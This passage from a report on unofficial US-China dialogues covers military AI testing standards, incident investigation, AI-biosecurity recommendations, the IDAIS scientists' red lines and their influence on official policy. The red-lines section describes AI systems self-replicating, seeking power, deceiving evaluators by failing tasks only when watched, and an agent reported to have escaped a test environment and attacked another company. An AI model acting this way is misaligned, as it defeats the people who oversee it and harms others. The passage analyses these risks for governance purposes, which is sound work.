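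The two projects may be connected, because their descriptions share a phrase. The Centre sought agreement on "weapons and related military systems with significant AI components", and CNAS uses the same phrase to describe the later work on testing. The Centre may have convened the earlier meetings before INHR and CNAS took over the series, or some of the same people may have drafted both texts. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a different series that the Centre has since run, in which Chinese and European experts met four times in 2024 and 2025.

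The Centre's release notice reports agreement only that "considering" restrictions like those in the code could make military systems safer and accidents or escalation less likely. A participant could agree with this and still object to particular restrictions. The Centre calls the text a draft and does not report that any government or military has adopted it.

### Green-Land and Blue-Land

Like the Brookings teams, the group also used case studies and simulations. The anonymous official described one to DefenseScoop, involving two countries with invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot, and the country that fired has to prove that it did not mean to attack and that an algorithm went wrong.

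Suppose the weapon is Green-Land's and its software mistook the plane for an incoming missile. Green-Land's government says so at once, but it would say the same if a commander had fired in anger, or if the government had ordered the attack and wanted to avoid retaliation. Blue-Land therefore learns almost nothing from the statement, and the wreckage may look the same in all three cases. In a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China, the official said, "nobody's going to believe either side".

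Green-Land could release the weapon's logs, but it has held them since the shot and could have altered them. It could also rerun the software on the recorded sensor data to show that the error recurs. Blue-Land would then have to trust that both the data and the software were genuine.

Evidence from before the shot is harder to dismiss. If Green-Land's testers had reported a year earlier that the software sometimes mistakes this type of plane for a missile, and Blue-Land could confirm the report's date, Green-Land's claim of an accident would be more believable. A promise to keep weapons under human control would not help in the same way, because even if Green-Land had made it sincerely, it might still be unable to prove what happened that day. The official similarly concluded that without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and transparency, a country cannot prove that it killed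 someone by accident.

Good testing can also make a claim of accident harder to believe. If Green-Land's records show one misidentification in a million trials, Blue-Land may reasonably doubt that the incident was another misidentification. The records best support Green-Land's claim when they show that the weapon fails in conditions like those of the incident. But Blue-Land can then accuse Green-Land of fielding a weapon it knew to be dangerous. A government that foresees this has a reason to keep its test results secret or to avoid looking for some faults.

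The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to begin with broad principles, and said that the Americans had moved the talks "from principles to practice". This account comes from an American and credits the American side with the change. In the Brookings dialogue, however, Fu Ying's team was already proposing detailed measures in 2020. Chinese experts in Shanahan's group may have been less interested in detail, but the official's description does not fit Chinese experts in general.

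The China-US Focus commentary *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) also predicts that unofficial talks on military AI will achieve the most when they deal with "practice rather than principles". It appeared a few weeks after the DefenseScoop article and uses similar language, so it may not be independent support.

### What a credible inquiry would have to establish

Neither country is likely to let the other investigate its military. The official doubted that China would admit the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The group therefore worked on standards for investigating an incident, which could be a death or the loss of major equipment, from a tank to a ship.

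In the Green-Land case, investigators would have to establish what the sensors recorded, how the software interpreted it, and whether that software was the version Green-Land had tested. They would also need to know what orders the commander had given and whether an operator saw the mistake in time to stop it. An inquiry that examined only the software could miss a deliberate order. The official added that the other country must be able to trust that the weapon will stay out of service until its owner has fixed the fault.

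The group kept the proposal on investigations in its finished work, which CNAS summarised in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). An unsigned and undated text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), describes the same 22 practices at greater length and may be another version of the white paper. The longer text lists four matters that standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" may cover.

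| What the standards may cover | How the question arises in the Green-Land case |
|---|---|
| The type and severity of incident that requires an investigation, and whether it takes place within or beyond national jurisdiction | The pilot's death would surely qualify, but a near miss might not. Blue-Land would probably want its own or neutral investigators to take part. |
| Procedures, including access to classified information and its publication or protection | Green-Land would have to reveal how its weapon recognises aircraft, which could help Blue-Land to deceive it. |
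| Mitigation and repair | Blue-Land would want evidence that Green-Land had corrected every weapon with the same software. |
| How much to disclose about the incident, the investigation and the repair | A short summary would protect secrets, but Blue-Land could not tell what Green-Land had left out. |

The text does not answer these questions. It recommends that governments and international agencies "consider establishing standards", but those standards have yet to be written. It also does not address whether foreigners should take part, even though the official had started with the problem that each country would keep them out.

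A related practice would have states publish some of their testing policies in advance, where national security allows. These could cover how they decide how rigorously to test a system, rank the severity of accidents, and review a weapon's legality. Publication would make it harder for Green-Land to invent a more convenient procedure after the event, and Blue-Land could check whether the inquiry had followed the published one, though the documents would not show what happened to the pilot.

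### The quarrel over error rates

The discussion of testing led to at least one angry exchange. The anonymous official recalled that when the group discussed acceptable error rates, "a Chinese official" said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he could really accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident. He replied, "Yeah, what's the cost of that? One dead American?"

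The former official said twice that the man might have been joking, but called the exchange "pretty contentious". DefenseScoop gives no date, no name and no Chinese account of the exchange. It is also unclear whether the speaker was a serving official, which would make the meeting closer to Track 1.5. One remembered remark is poor evidence of how much risk the Chinese military would accept.

The 75 per cent figure also means little unless the reader knows what it measures. If it means that a weapon has a 25 per cent chance of causing an accident each time it engages a target, and each engagement is independent, the chance of at least one accident in five engagements is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent. Even a weapon that is safe in 99.9 per cent of engagements has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one accident over 1,000 engagements. The figure could instead refer to missions,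 or to the share of targets that the software identifies correctly.

Different errors also have different consequences. An air defence system that fires readily will stop more missiles than one that waits for better evidence, but it will also hit more airliners. To agree on a safety level, the two countries would first have to settle which mistakes to count and how to weigh them against military effectiveness.

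None of the 22 practices sets a numerical limit. The closest, in the *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, would require militaries to keep the errors of generative AI in weapon control and critical decision support within "negligible limits" and to specify those limits clearly, but each military could decide what counts as negligible.

### The 22 practices for testing

Before the Thailand meeting, the American team discussed its plans with officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices. It planned to work towards finalising the proposed testing standards in Thailand and then report back to the Pentagon. The Thailand meeting itself cannot be confirmed from the interviews. No interviewee described a comparable briefing in Beijing. One participant said only that Americans talk to their former colleagues and "hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side".

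The group finished the standards, but not in Thailand. According to CNAS, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed the white paper in December 2024, after almost two years of discussion and revision. CNAS presents it as the work of academics in a Track II dialogue.

Much of the paper deals with how AI differs from older military software. A conventional program usually does the same thing until somebody rewrites it, whereas some AI systems keep learning after deployment. This "online learning" could help a weapon adapt, but it could also put the weapon in an untested state and give an enemy a chance to feed it misleading data. The experts therefore wanted militaries to keep testing a system until they retire it, and to test it again before sending it to a different environment, since a system that identifies vehicles well in a desert may do badly in a city.

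They also wanted test data to resemble real operations as closely as possible. Militaries have few recordings of real enemy targets, so the longer text allows them to add synthetic data if they can show where their data came from and that it is of good quality. They wanted teams of testers to attack the system deliberately to find faults that its designers did not expect. They also wanted militaries to test whether operators can still supervise the system under operational conditions. This test gives practical content to "human oversight", which the Brookings teams had left undefined. An officer who has a button to stop a weapon but too little time to press it would fail.

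Two of the paper's proposed practices could affect much more than individual weapons. Under one, testers would identify catastrophic errors that could occur in operations, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems", which would include those for nuclear weapons. Under the other, states would follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, meaning that they would act cautiously, pause and review a new system when its effects are unknown or disputed. Taken literally, the second practice would delay many of the weapons both militaries are developing. The paper does not specify how long a pause should last or who should decide to end it.

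The experts left the question of enforcement to governments, which they said "should consider" whether some practices could become legally or politically binding. China-US Focus had pointed out in June 2024 that even parallel promises by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce. An outsider cannot tell from a weapon's appearance how thoroughly its owner has tested the software. The paper is therefore most useful to a military that already wants to test carefully. Neither the summary nor the longer text reports that the Pentagon or the Chinese military has adopted any of the practices.

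### From weapons testing to biological risks

In the interviews before the Thailand meeting, the anonymous official said the group would next discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. The concern was that a large language model could help people with less training use biological design tools, which can propose new proteins and other molecules. The same combination might help a scientist find a drug or a terrorist make a weapon. The official hoped to produce standards like those on testing, but did not expect to do so at that meeting alone.

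During 2025, members of INHR's working group met other specialists in Geneva and Shanghai, and online. They presented 20 recommendations at the UN in Geneva on 12 December. INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) lists Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University and Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins University among the speakers.

The recommendations concentrate on biological harms that could have a global impact, and mention chemical weapons only in a heading. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, should screen the requested sequences and check who their customers are. This would make it harder to turn a dangerous design into a real organism, whichever AI model produced the design. Governments should also have AI models tested for dangerous biological abilities. Testers should not make a dangerous organism to prove that a model's instructions work, but could use a safe substitute.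 INHR also wants them to test AI models together with laboratory robots and other tools, because a model that seems harmless alone may be dangerous in combination.

The most practical proposal for US-China relations may be that each government name one technical contact for AI and biosecurity. The proposal on models that anyone can download is more cautious. Governments would only consider when they might restrict access, for instance to models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

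The Chinese endorsers of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* include a Tianjin University biosecurity centre, Concordia AI and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The American endorsers include Johns Hopkins' Center for Health Security. CACDA is not on the list. CNAS helped with the drafting but has a policy of not endorsing such texts, and INHR notes that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect every participant's views. Another copy of the document omits St Petersburg State University from the endorsers and adds organisations from Belgium and Hong Kong. Neither copy lists a government as an endorser.

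Founders Pledge later funded further talks, apparently INHR's, on biosecurity, AI agents and the challenges of AGI. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) describes this funding as one of the most cost-effective ways to influence international discussion of extreme risks from AI and biotechnology, though the charity is assessing its own grant.

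## Loss of control enters the talks: scientists, companies and Kissinger, 2023 to 2025

The military dialogues dealt with weapons, which have an owner, a purpose and a chain of command. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and Chinese companies were soon building rivals. The general-purpose models behind these products can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, including subjects that would help a criminal. Developers also wanted the models to carry out longer tasks with less supervision. An accident with such a system could begin in a company's data centre and involve neither country's military.

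Computer scientists and AI companies therefore joined the security experts. In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Bengio and Hinton, who both work in Canada, helped to develop the neural networks behind today's models. Four of the paper's 24 authors worked in China, including Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Andrew Yao, whom the University of Oxford (2024) calls China's first winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. All four China-based authors later signed statements by IDAIS, as did Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had helped to start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

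### Kissinger's visit and the nuclear analogy

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, at first doubted that states could agree to limit AI. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) reports his argument that a country benefits when its rival doesn't know what its AI can do, so it has little desire to share information. By November 2022 he was describing AI as the new frontier of arms control. He told an audience in Washington that without limits "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe", according to Ignatius's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*.

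Kissinger, aged 100, met Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023. He held no office, but he had access to a head of state that few participants in Track II talks have. Three months later he and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, published an article arguing for talks between the two governments. They mention discussions with "key scientists in both governments" but not the visit, so the article isn't evidence that Kissinger raised AI with Xi.

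*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) compares the United States and China to the Cold War superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but neither wanted other states or terrorists to get the bomb. Each could also be hurt if the other lost control of a weapon, so they told each other how they kept their arsenals secure. Kissinger and Allison argue that the United States and China, as the only two countries able to train the most advanced models, have a short time to set limits before others catch up.

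They reject a pause in development, a ban and a global authority over AI. Each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty, and they write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. They cite the 1946 American plan to put all atomic weapons under a UN authority, which the Soviet Union refused.

Kissinger and Allison also concede three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and so inspectors cannot count it as they would count missiles, and it advances too fast for negotiations that last decades. The second difference weakens their comparison most, because they say arms control worked where each side could check what the other was doing, and they suggest no other way to check AI.

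Their near-term proposal needed no verification. Biden and Xi would meet privately and discuss how each assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. The two leaders would then appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track II. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow much later.

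*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, published by an Australian policy institute in The Strategist, objected that Washington could hardly ask Beijing to help stop the spread of AI while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. The Soviet precedent only partly answers this objection, because Moscow already had plenty of nuclear weapons when it opposed their spread, whereas the chip controls are meant to keep China behind. Allison nevertheless held to the comparison, calling nuclear weapons the most recent analogous case (Allison 2024).

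### The company talks in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had been meeting Chinese experts in private. Their scientists and policy staff met the Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, a summary of the report in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions sent people. The newsletter Ben's Bites, which also relays the report, adds that Google DeepMind did not attend but received a briefing, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away.

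The meetings therefore brought companies together with scholars, although some headlines described them as talks between companies. The American and Canadian participants could describe how they tested their own models, and the Chinese participants could explain official thinking and research. But nobody at the meetings could promise that a large Chinese technology firm would change a product.

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that the main aim was to underscore the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of widely used AI models, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). American, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings.

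The known agenda items concern misuse more than loss of control. Weekly Voice, another outlet that summarised the report, lists misinformation, threats to social cohesion and investment in safety research. A participant said later meetings would look for technical ways to make AI follow the legal and cultural standards "for each society". That phrase probably made agreement easier, because Americans and Chinese could share methods for making a model follow rules without agreeing on the rules, which in China include political censorship.

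DailyAI reports one argument for starting with these two countries, which is that if they agree, "it makes it much easier to bring the others along". No agreed text from the Geneva talks is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the two sides agreed on anything. The companies also had an interest in appearing responsible while governments were deciding how to regulate them.

### Ditchley, October 2023

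Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and chose to publish a statement. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023 and says that more than 20 experts attended but only some signed. FAR.AI, an American research organisation, ran the event with CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) announced the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

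IDAIS (2023) warned that future systems "may escape human control altogether" and that AI could threaten human existence within decades. It asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine the most advanced developers. The statement also called for "clear red lines", but did not say what they should be. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

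Shutting down every copy of a model requires knowing where the copies are. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes a model for anyone to download, neither the company nor a government can recall it. The IDAIS signatories of 2026 called such releases "irreversible".

The Ditchley signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. A week earlier, a group of prominent researchers had made almost the same demand in a letter. Mukherjee (2023), in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*, reports that the letter asked for a third to go to "safety and ethical use", a broader category that could include work on bias or privacy.

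A company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research, none of it on safety, would have to raise its spending by half, to $3 billion, to meet the one-third target without cutting other research. It could also comply by relabelling existing work as safety research, because the signatories did not say how to count work that improves both safety and sales, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. No IDAIS statement names a company that has adopted the target.

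### Beijing, March 2024, and the five red lines

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list of red lines, which the Ditchley meeting had not done. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits and describes the list as incomplete. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names 24 signatories of the statement, including the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research.

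The wording of each line affects how a breach could be detected. Under the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception, no system should "be able to" do these things, so a test in a sealed laboratory could reveal a breach before the system harmed anyone. The line on power seeking applies to what a system does, and the one on weapons to what people can do with its help.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A model would break the rule on copying if testers found a second working copy of it on a machine where nobody had agreed to put it. A system would break the rule on improvement if it built a successor at least as capable as itself without a person's approval and help. On a strict reading, a company would also break this rule if its staff gave AI agents general permission to develop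 the next model and then took no part in the work.

**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". If an engineer asks an AI agent to repair one web page and it gives itself control of the company's whole network, it has crossed the line, because neither the task nor the engineer required that. An agent that buys extra computing time is a harder case, because the purchase might be part of its job. The signatories did not define "unduly", which makes this the vaguest of the five.

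**Assisting weapon development.** The signatories said no AI system should "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers could test this by giving two groups with similar training a harmless task that requires the same skills as weapon design, letting only one group use the system, and comparing the results. They would still have to decide how large a difference is substantial. The signatories added that systems must not violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, so the signatories presumably meant that an AI system should not help anyone do what the treaties forbid.

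**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, a cyberattack that causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Investigators would need evidence that no person directed the attack, and an estimate of the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had "escaped" a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Fortune, 2026). No person seems to have directed that attack. Whether it was harmful enough depends on the damage, for which the statement sets no figure. But because the line forbids the ability, a system that can break into a company unprompted may have crossed it even if this attack did little damage.

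**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other four lines. Testers might find that a model repeatedly fails a dangerous task during an official evaluation, then completes the same task when nothing suggests it is being watched. But they can observe deception only when it partly fails. If a model deceives them completely, they will record it as safe, and its good results on the other four lines will not be evidence of safety.

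This last problem has become more of a practical concern since 2024. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI Governance Tracker's summary of the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs. The summary also reports that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

To enforce the red lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Under their proposal, countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found that their rules fell short of a global standard. The signatories also repeated the demand that a third of R&D budgets go to safety.

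### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. The Safe AI Forum, which now organises IDAIS, held it with the Berggruen Institute, one of the funders of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the meeting as an attempt to work out how to prevent breaches of the Beijing red lines.

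IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mainly adds a warning stage before each red line. A model below an "early-warning threshold" of capability would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, like those engineers prepare in other dangerous industries. Independent auditors would check the case, and governments could forbid further training until outside experts approved it. After release, the system would still be monitored, and it would shut down automatically if it operated in conditions its safety case did not cover.

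The Venice signatories also addressed how one country could check another's promises, a problem Kissinger and Allison had left open. They proposed research on audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The chip mechanisms may be the hardest to agree on, because American companies design many of the chips and Beijing might suspect that a verification device could also be used for spying. The signatories replaced the one-third target with funds for independent research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI R&D. They asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI.

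In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai, just before China's annual World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's chief executive was one of the signatories. The statement called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design.

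The fifth meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, turned to more immediate dangers. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from the institute that Yao leads, confirms that all four founders took part. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who could use AI to launch cyberattacks or make pathogens. The signatories expected that within a year, people with minimal capacity would acquire some of the cyberattack abilities of states. Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the risks the world should prepare for earlier.

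| Meeting | Main concern | Red lines | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Misuse, and future systems that escape control | Crossing one should trigger shutdown; none listed | At least a third of developers' AI R&D, and the same proportion from governments |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Five listed | At least a third, from developers and government funders |
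| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that could come at any time | The Beijing lines, with early-warning thresholds | Funds that grow to a "significant fraction" of global AI R&D |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems, including existing ones | Global lines that outsiders can verify | Investment in systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | No new list; cyber thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release | "Sustained investment", with no figure |

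The London text is the most practical of the five. Its signatories asked, for example, that developers give defenders early access to a model so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen all orders. They also said that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Both governments have reason to fear hackers and terrorists, so either could act on these requests without first accepting the scientists' view of future AI.

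### How far this is agreement between the two countries

Thirteen of the 24 people who signed the Beijing red lines were based in China and only about five in the United States. The others worked in Britain, Singapore and Canada, where Hinton and Bengio, the most famous Western signatories, were based. The organisers accurately describe the meetings as Chinese and Western or international, but newspapers and advocates who cite them as agreement between Washington and Beijing exaggerate.

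Few signatories have held high office. Fu Ying is the most prominent Chinese exception. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, signed in Venice. Few signatories come from companies, either. A researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody on the lists for the first four meetings gives a post at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The statements do not bind any government or company, including the signatories' employers.

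The convenors also chose whom to invite, and all four of them already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Agreement among their guests therefore shows only that some eminent scientists in both countries share this fear. Even so, some participants at Ditchley did not sign, and Tsinghua AIR gives no reasons. Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the Venice text was relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might come about. The Beijing list partly addresses this by naming specific abilities, but it doesn't cover how likely a system is to acquire them.

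The organisers' stated aims at Ditchley were more modest than a US-China agreement. They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare further cooperation. After the Beijing meeting, Bengio argued that the leading AI countries must collaborate to understand the dangers, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In the Beijing text, the IDAIS signatories also cited the Cold War as a precedent, writing that international coordination by scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe. By that account the scientists did not succeed alone, so the precedent supports the IDAIS meetings only if governments act on their recommendations.

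IDAIS has had better access to officials in China than in the United States. After both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, whom the organisers do not name. The organisers, who wanted a favourable response, report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". While in Shanghai in 2025, Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. The organisers describe no comparable session with senior American officials, although the unnamed policymakers in Venice may have included some.

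### Traces in official documents

In October 2023, the same month as the Ditchley meeting, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) called for AI to become more "controllable". Beijing therefore did not need IDAIS to suggest that people should control AI, and similar wording in a Chinese document does not prove that the scientists supplied it.

The influence of the red lines is easier to see in Chinese research institutions. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, and an accompanying report described tests of 18 models against the framework's red lines and early-warning indicators. The framework covers self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, much like the Beijing list, and its warning stage resembles the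 one proposed in Venice. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. But the laboratory's director had proposed his own yellow and red lines in July 2024, before Venice, so the influence may have gone both ways.

Two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. The academy runs a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. That same week it released a new version, in which companies promise to assess misuse in high-risk settings and join global dialogues on safety. The new version does not define the most advanced risks, and none of its commitments are as specific as the IDAIS lines.

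The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, sees a broader influence in the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed group of leading institutions. It credits Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and argues that foreign ideas about AI safety can spread into a different political system without a treaty. Carnegie was assessing ideas that its own president, Cuéllar, had endorsed by signing the Venice statement.

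China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in July 2025, also shares elements with the Venice text, including emergency response, information sharing about threats and mutual recognition of safety tests. Concordia AI cautions that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and that no ministry has been publicly assigned to carry it out.

A year later, at the 2026 conference, Xi himself used the scientists' term, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to coordinate on AI. The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier case of Xi mentioning this risk from AI. It suggests that he probably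 did not mean exactly what the scientists mean. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI. A government could pursue that aim through censorship or labour policy without testing whether a model deceives its developers.

The American documents provide less evidence. A White House (2024) statement on the official Geneva talks refers to "the risks associated with advanced AI systems", a phrase too general to trace to any one group of scientists. The link is more direct in Singapore, where the head of the AI safety institute, Kwok-Yan Lam, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also has a section on how to assess the risk of losing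 control.

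## Did the unofficial talks shape the official steps of 2023 and 2024?

When the same phrase appears in a scientists' statement and a government document, the phrase may have come to both from another source. The same doubt applies to the larger claim, made by participants in the military dialogues, that years of private meetings helped bring the two governments to discuss AI and then to agree on a principle about nuclear weapons.

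Three official steps are at issue. On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to open government talks on AI. On 14 May 2024 their officials held those talks in Geneva. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents declared that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments announced

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which records that the leaders saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and "improve AI safety through U ...". *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported only that the presidents had agreed "to establish" such talks. The Carnegie Endowment called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and content of the talks remained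 unclear.

The Geneva meeting produced no joint text. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the delegations "exchanged perspectives" on AI safety and risk management. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, ends by saying that both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and promised to carry out what their presidents had agreed.

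In Lima the two governments used identical words for the main point. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) refer to "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in the passage on AI in both texts. The White House added that the leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the Chinese text has no such sentence. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, this "mutual declaration" fell short of a formal agreement.

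### What would count as influence

Participants in the unofficial talks may have come up with an idea that officials would not otherwise have pursued. They may have prepared officials to accept an idea from elsewhere, by explaining the technology or by showing that well-connected people on the other side could accept the idea. Or the unofficial talks may have covered the same subjects as the official ones without affecting them.

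Each possibility would leave different evidence. If a dialogue originated an idea, there should be a dated proposal from its members that is older than any government's version, and ideally an official who remembers adopting it. If the talks prepared officials to accept a step, there should be an official who doubted it and then supported it after hearing from participants. If the talks ran in parallel, the governments' files should show that they had chosen the step before any briefing arrived. Neither government has opened those files, so the question has to be judged from dates and testimony.

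Officials' silence is weak evidence about whether the talks mattered. Edelman values Track II because governments can deny any connection with its results, and an official who wants to keep that deniability will not publicly credit an unofficial meeting, even one that mattered.

### Sarah Beran and the military contacts

Sarah Beran, the former White House official, has given good testimony of a link between unofficial and official talks, though about military contacts rather than AI. She told KPBS that her side used Track II meetings to float terms for renewing these contacts before negotiating them formally. At Woodside, the presidents restored contacts at several levels, which the White House listed as high-level communication, talks on defence policy, meetings on military safety at sea, and telephone calls between regional commanders.

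Beran held office at the time, remembers roughly what her side suggested, and can describe what her government did next. None of the witnesses who connect Track II with the AI steps meets all three of these conditions. Her account is also incomplete, because she did not tell KPBS how the Chinese participants responded or whether the final terms matched the ones she had suggested.

The influence Beran describes is also more modest than Track II participants sometimes claim. Serving officials chose the ideas and used the unofficial meetings to learn what Beijing might accept while the military channel was closed. The scholars and former officials at the meetings may have improved the plan, but she does not say they came up with it.

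The White House could have used Track II in the same way for AI in 2023, when it had no official channel on the subject. KPBS quotes Beran on why AI is difficult to discuss but not on any AI proposal her side raised, though the reporter may not have asked about one.

### What the participants claim

Four Americans who took part in the unofficial talks have linked them to the official steps on AI. Colin Kahl and Ryan Hass belong to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and Jack Shanahan and an anonymous former official belong to the group that met in Thailand. They know what the participants discussed but are less well placed to know why Biden or Xi acted. All four also have an interest in showing that their work had results.

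Kahl claims the least influence for the dialogue. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, he said that participants in the dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he was "proud to say" the presidents had since endorsed the principle. He placed the agreement before the presidents' public endorsement, but did not say that they or their staffs had taken the principle from the dialogue.

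In April 2024, a few weeks before the Geneva talks, Hass and Kahl wrote in their Brookings commentary that both teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the governments "gain confidence in dealing directly with each other". Hass also wrote in a thread on X, which the blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024) reposted, that he and Kahl had selected some points of consensus to support planning for the official talks. Neither text names an official who gained confidence or used the points.

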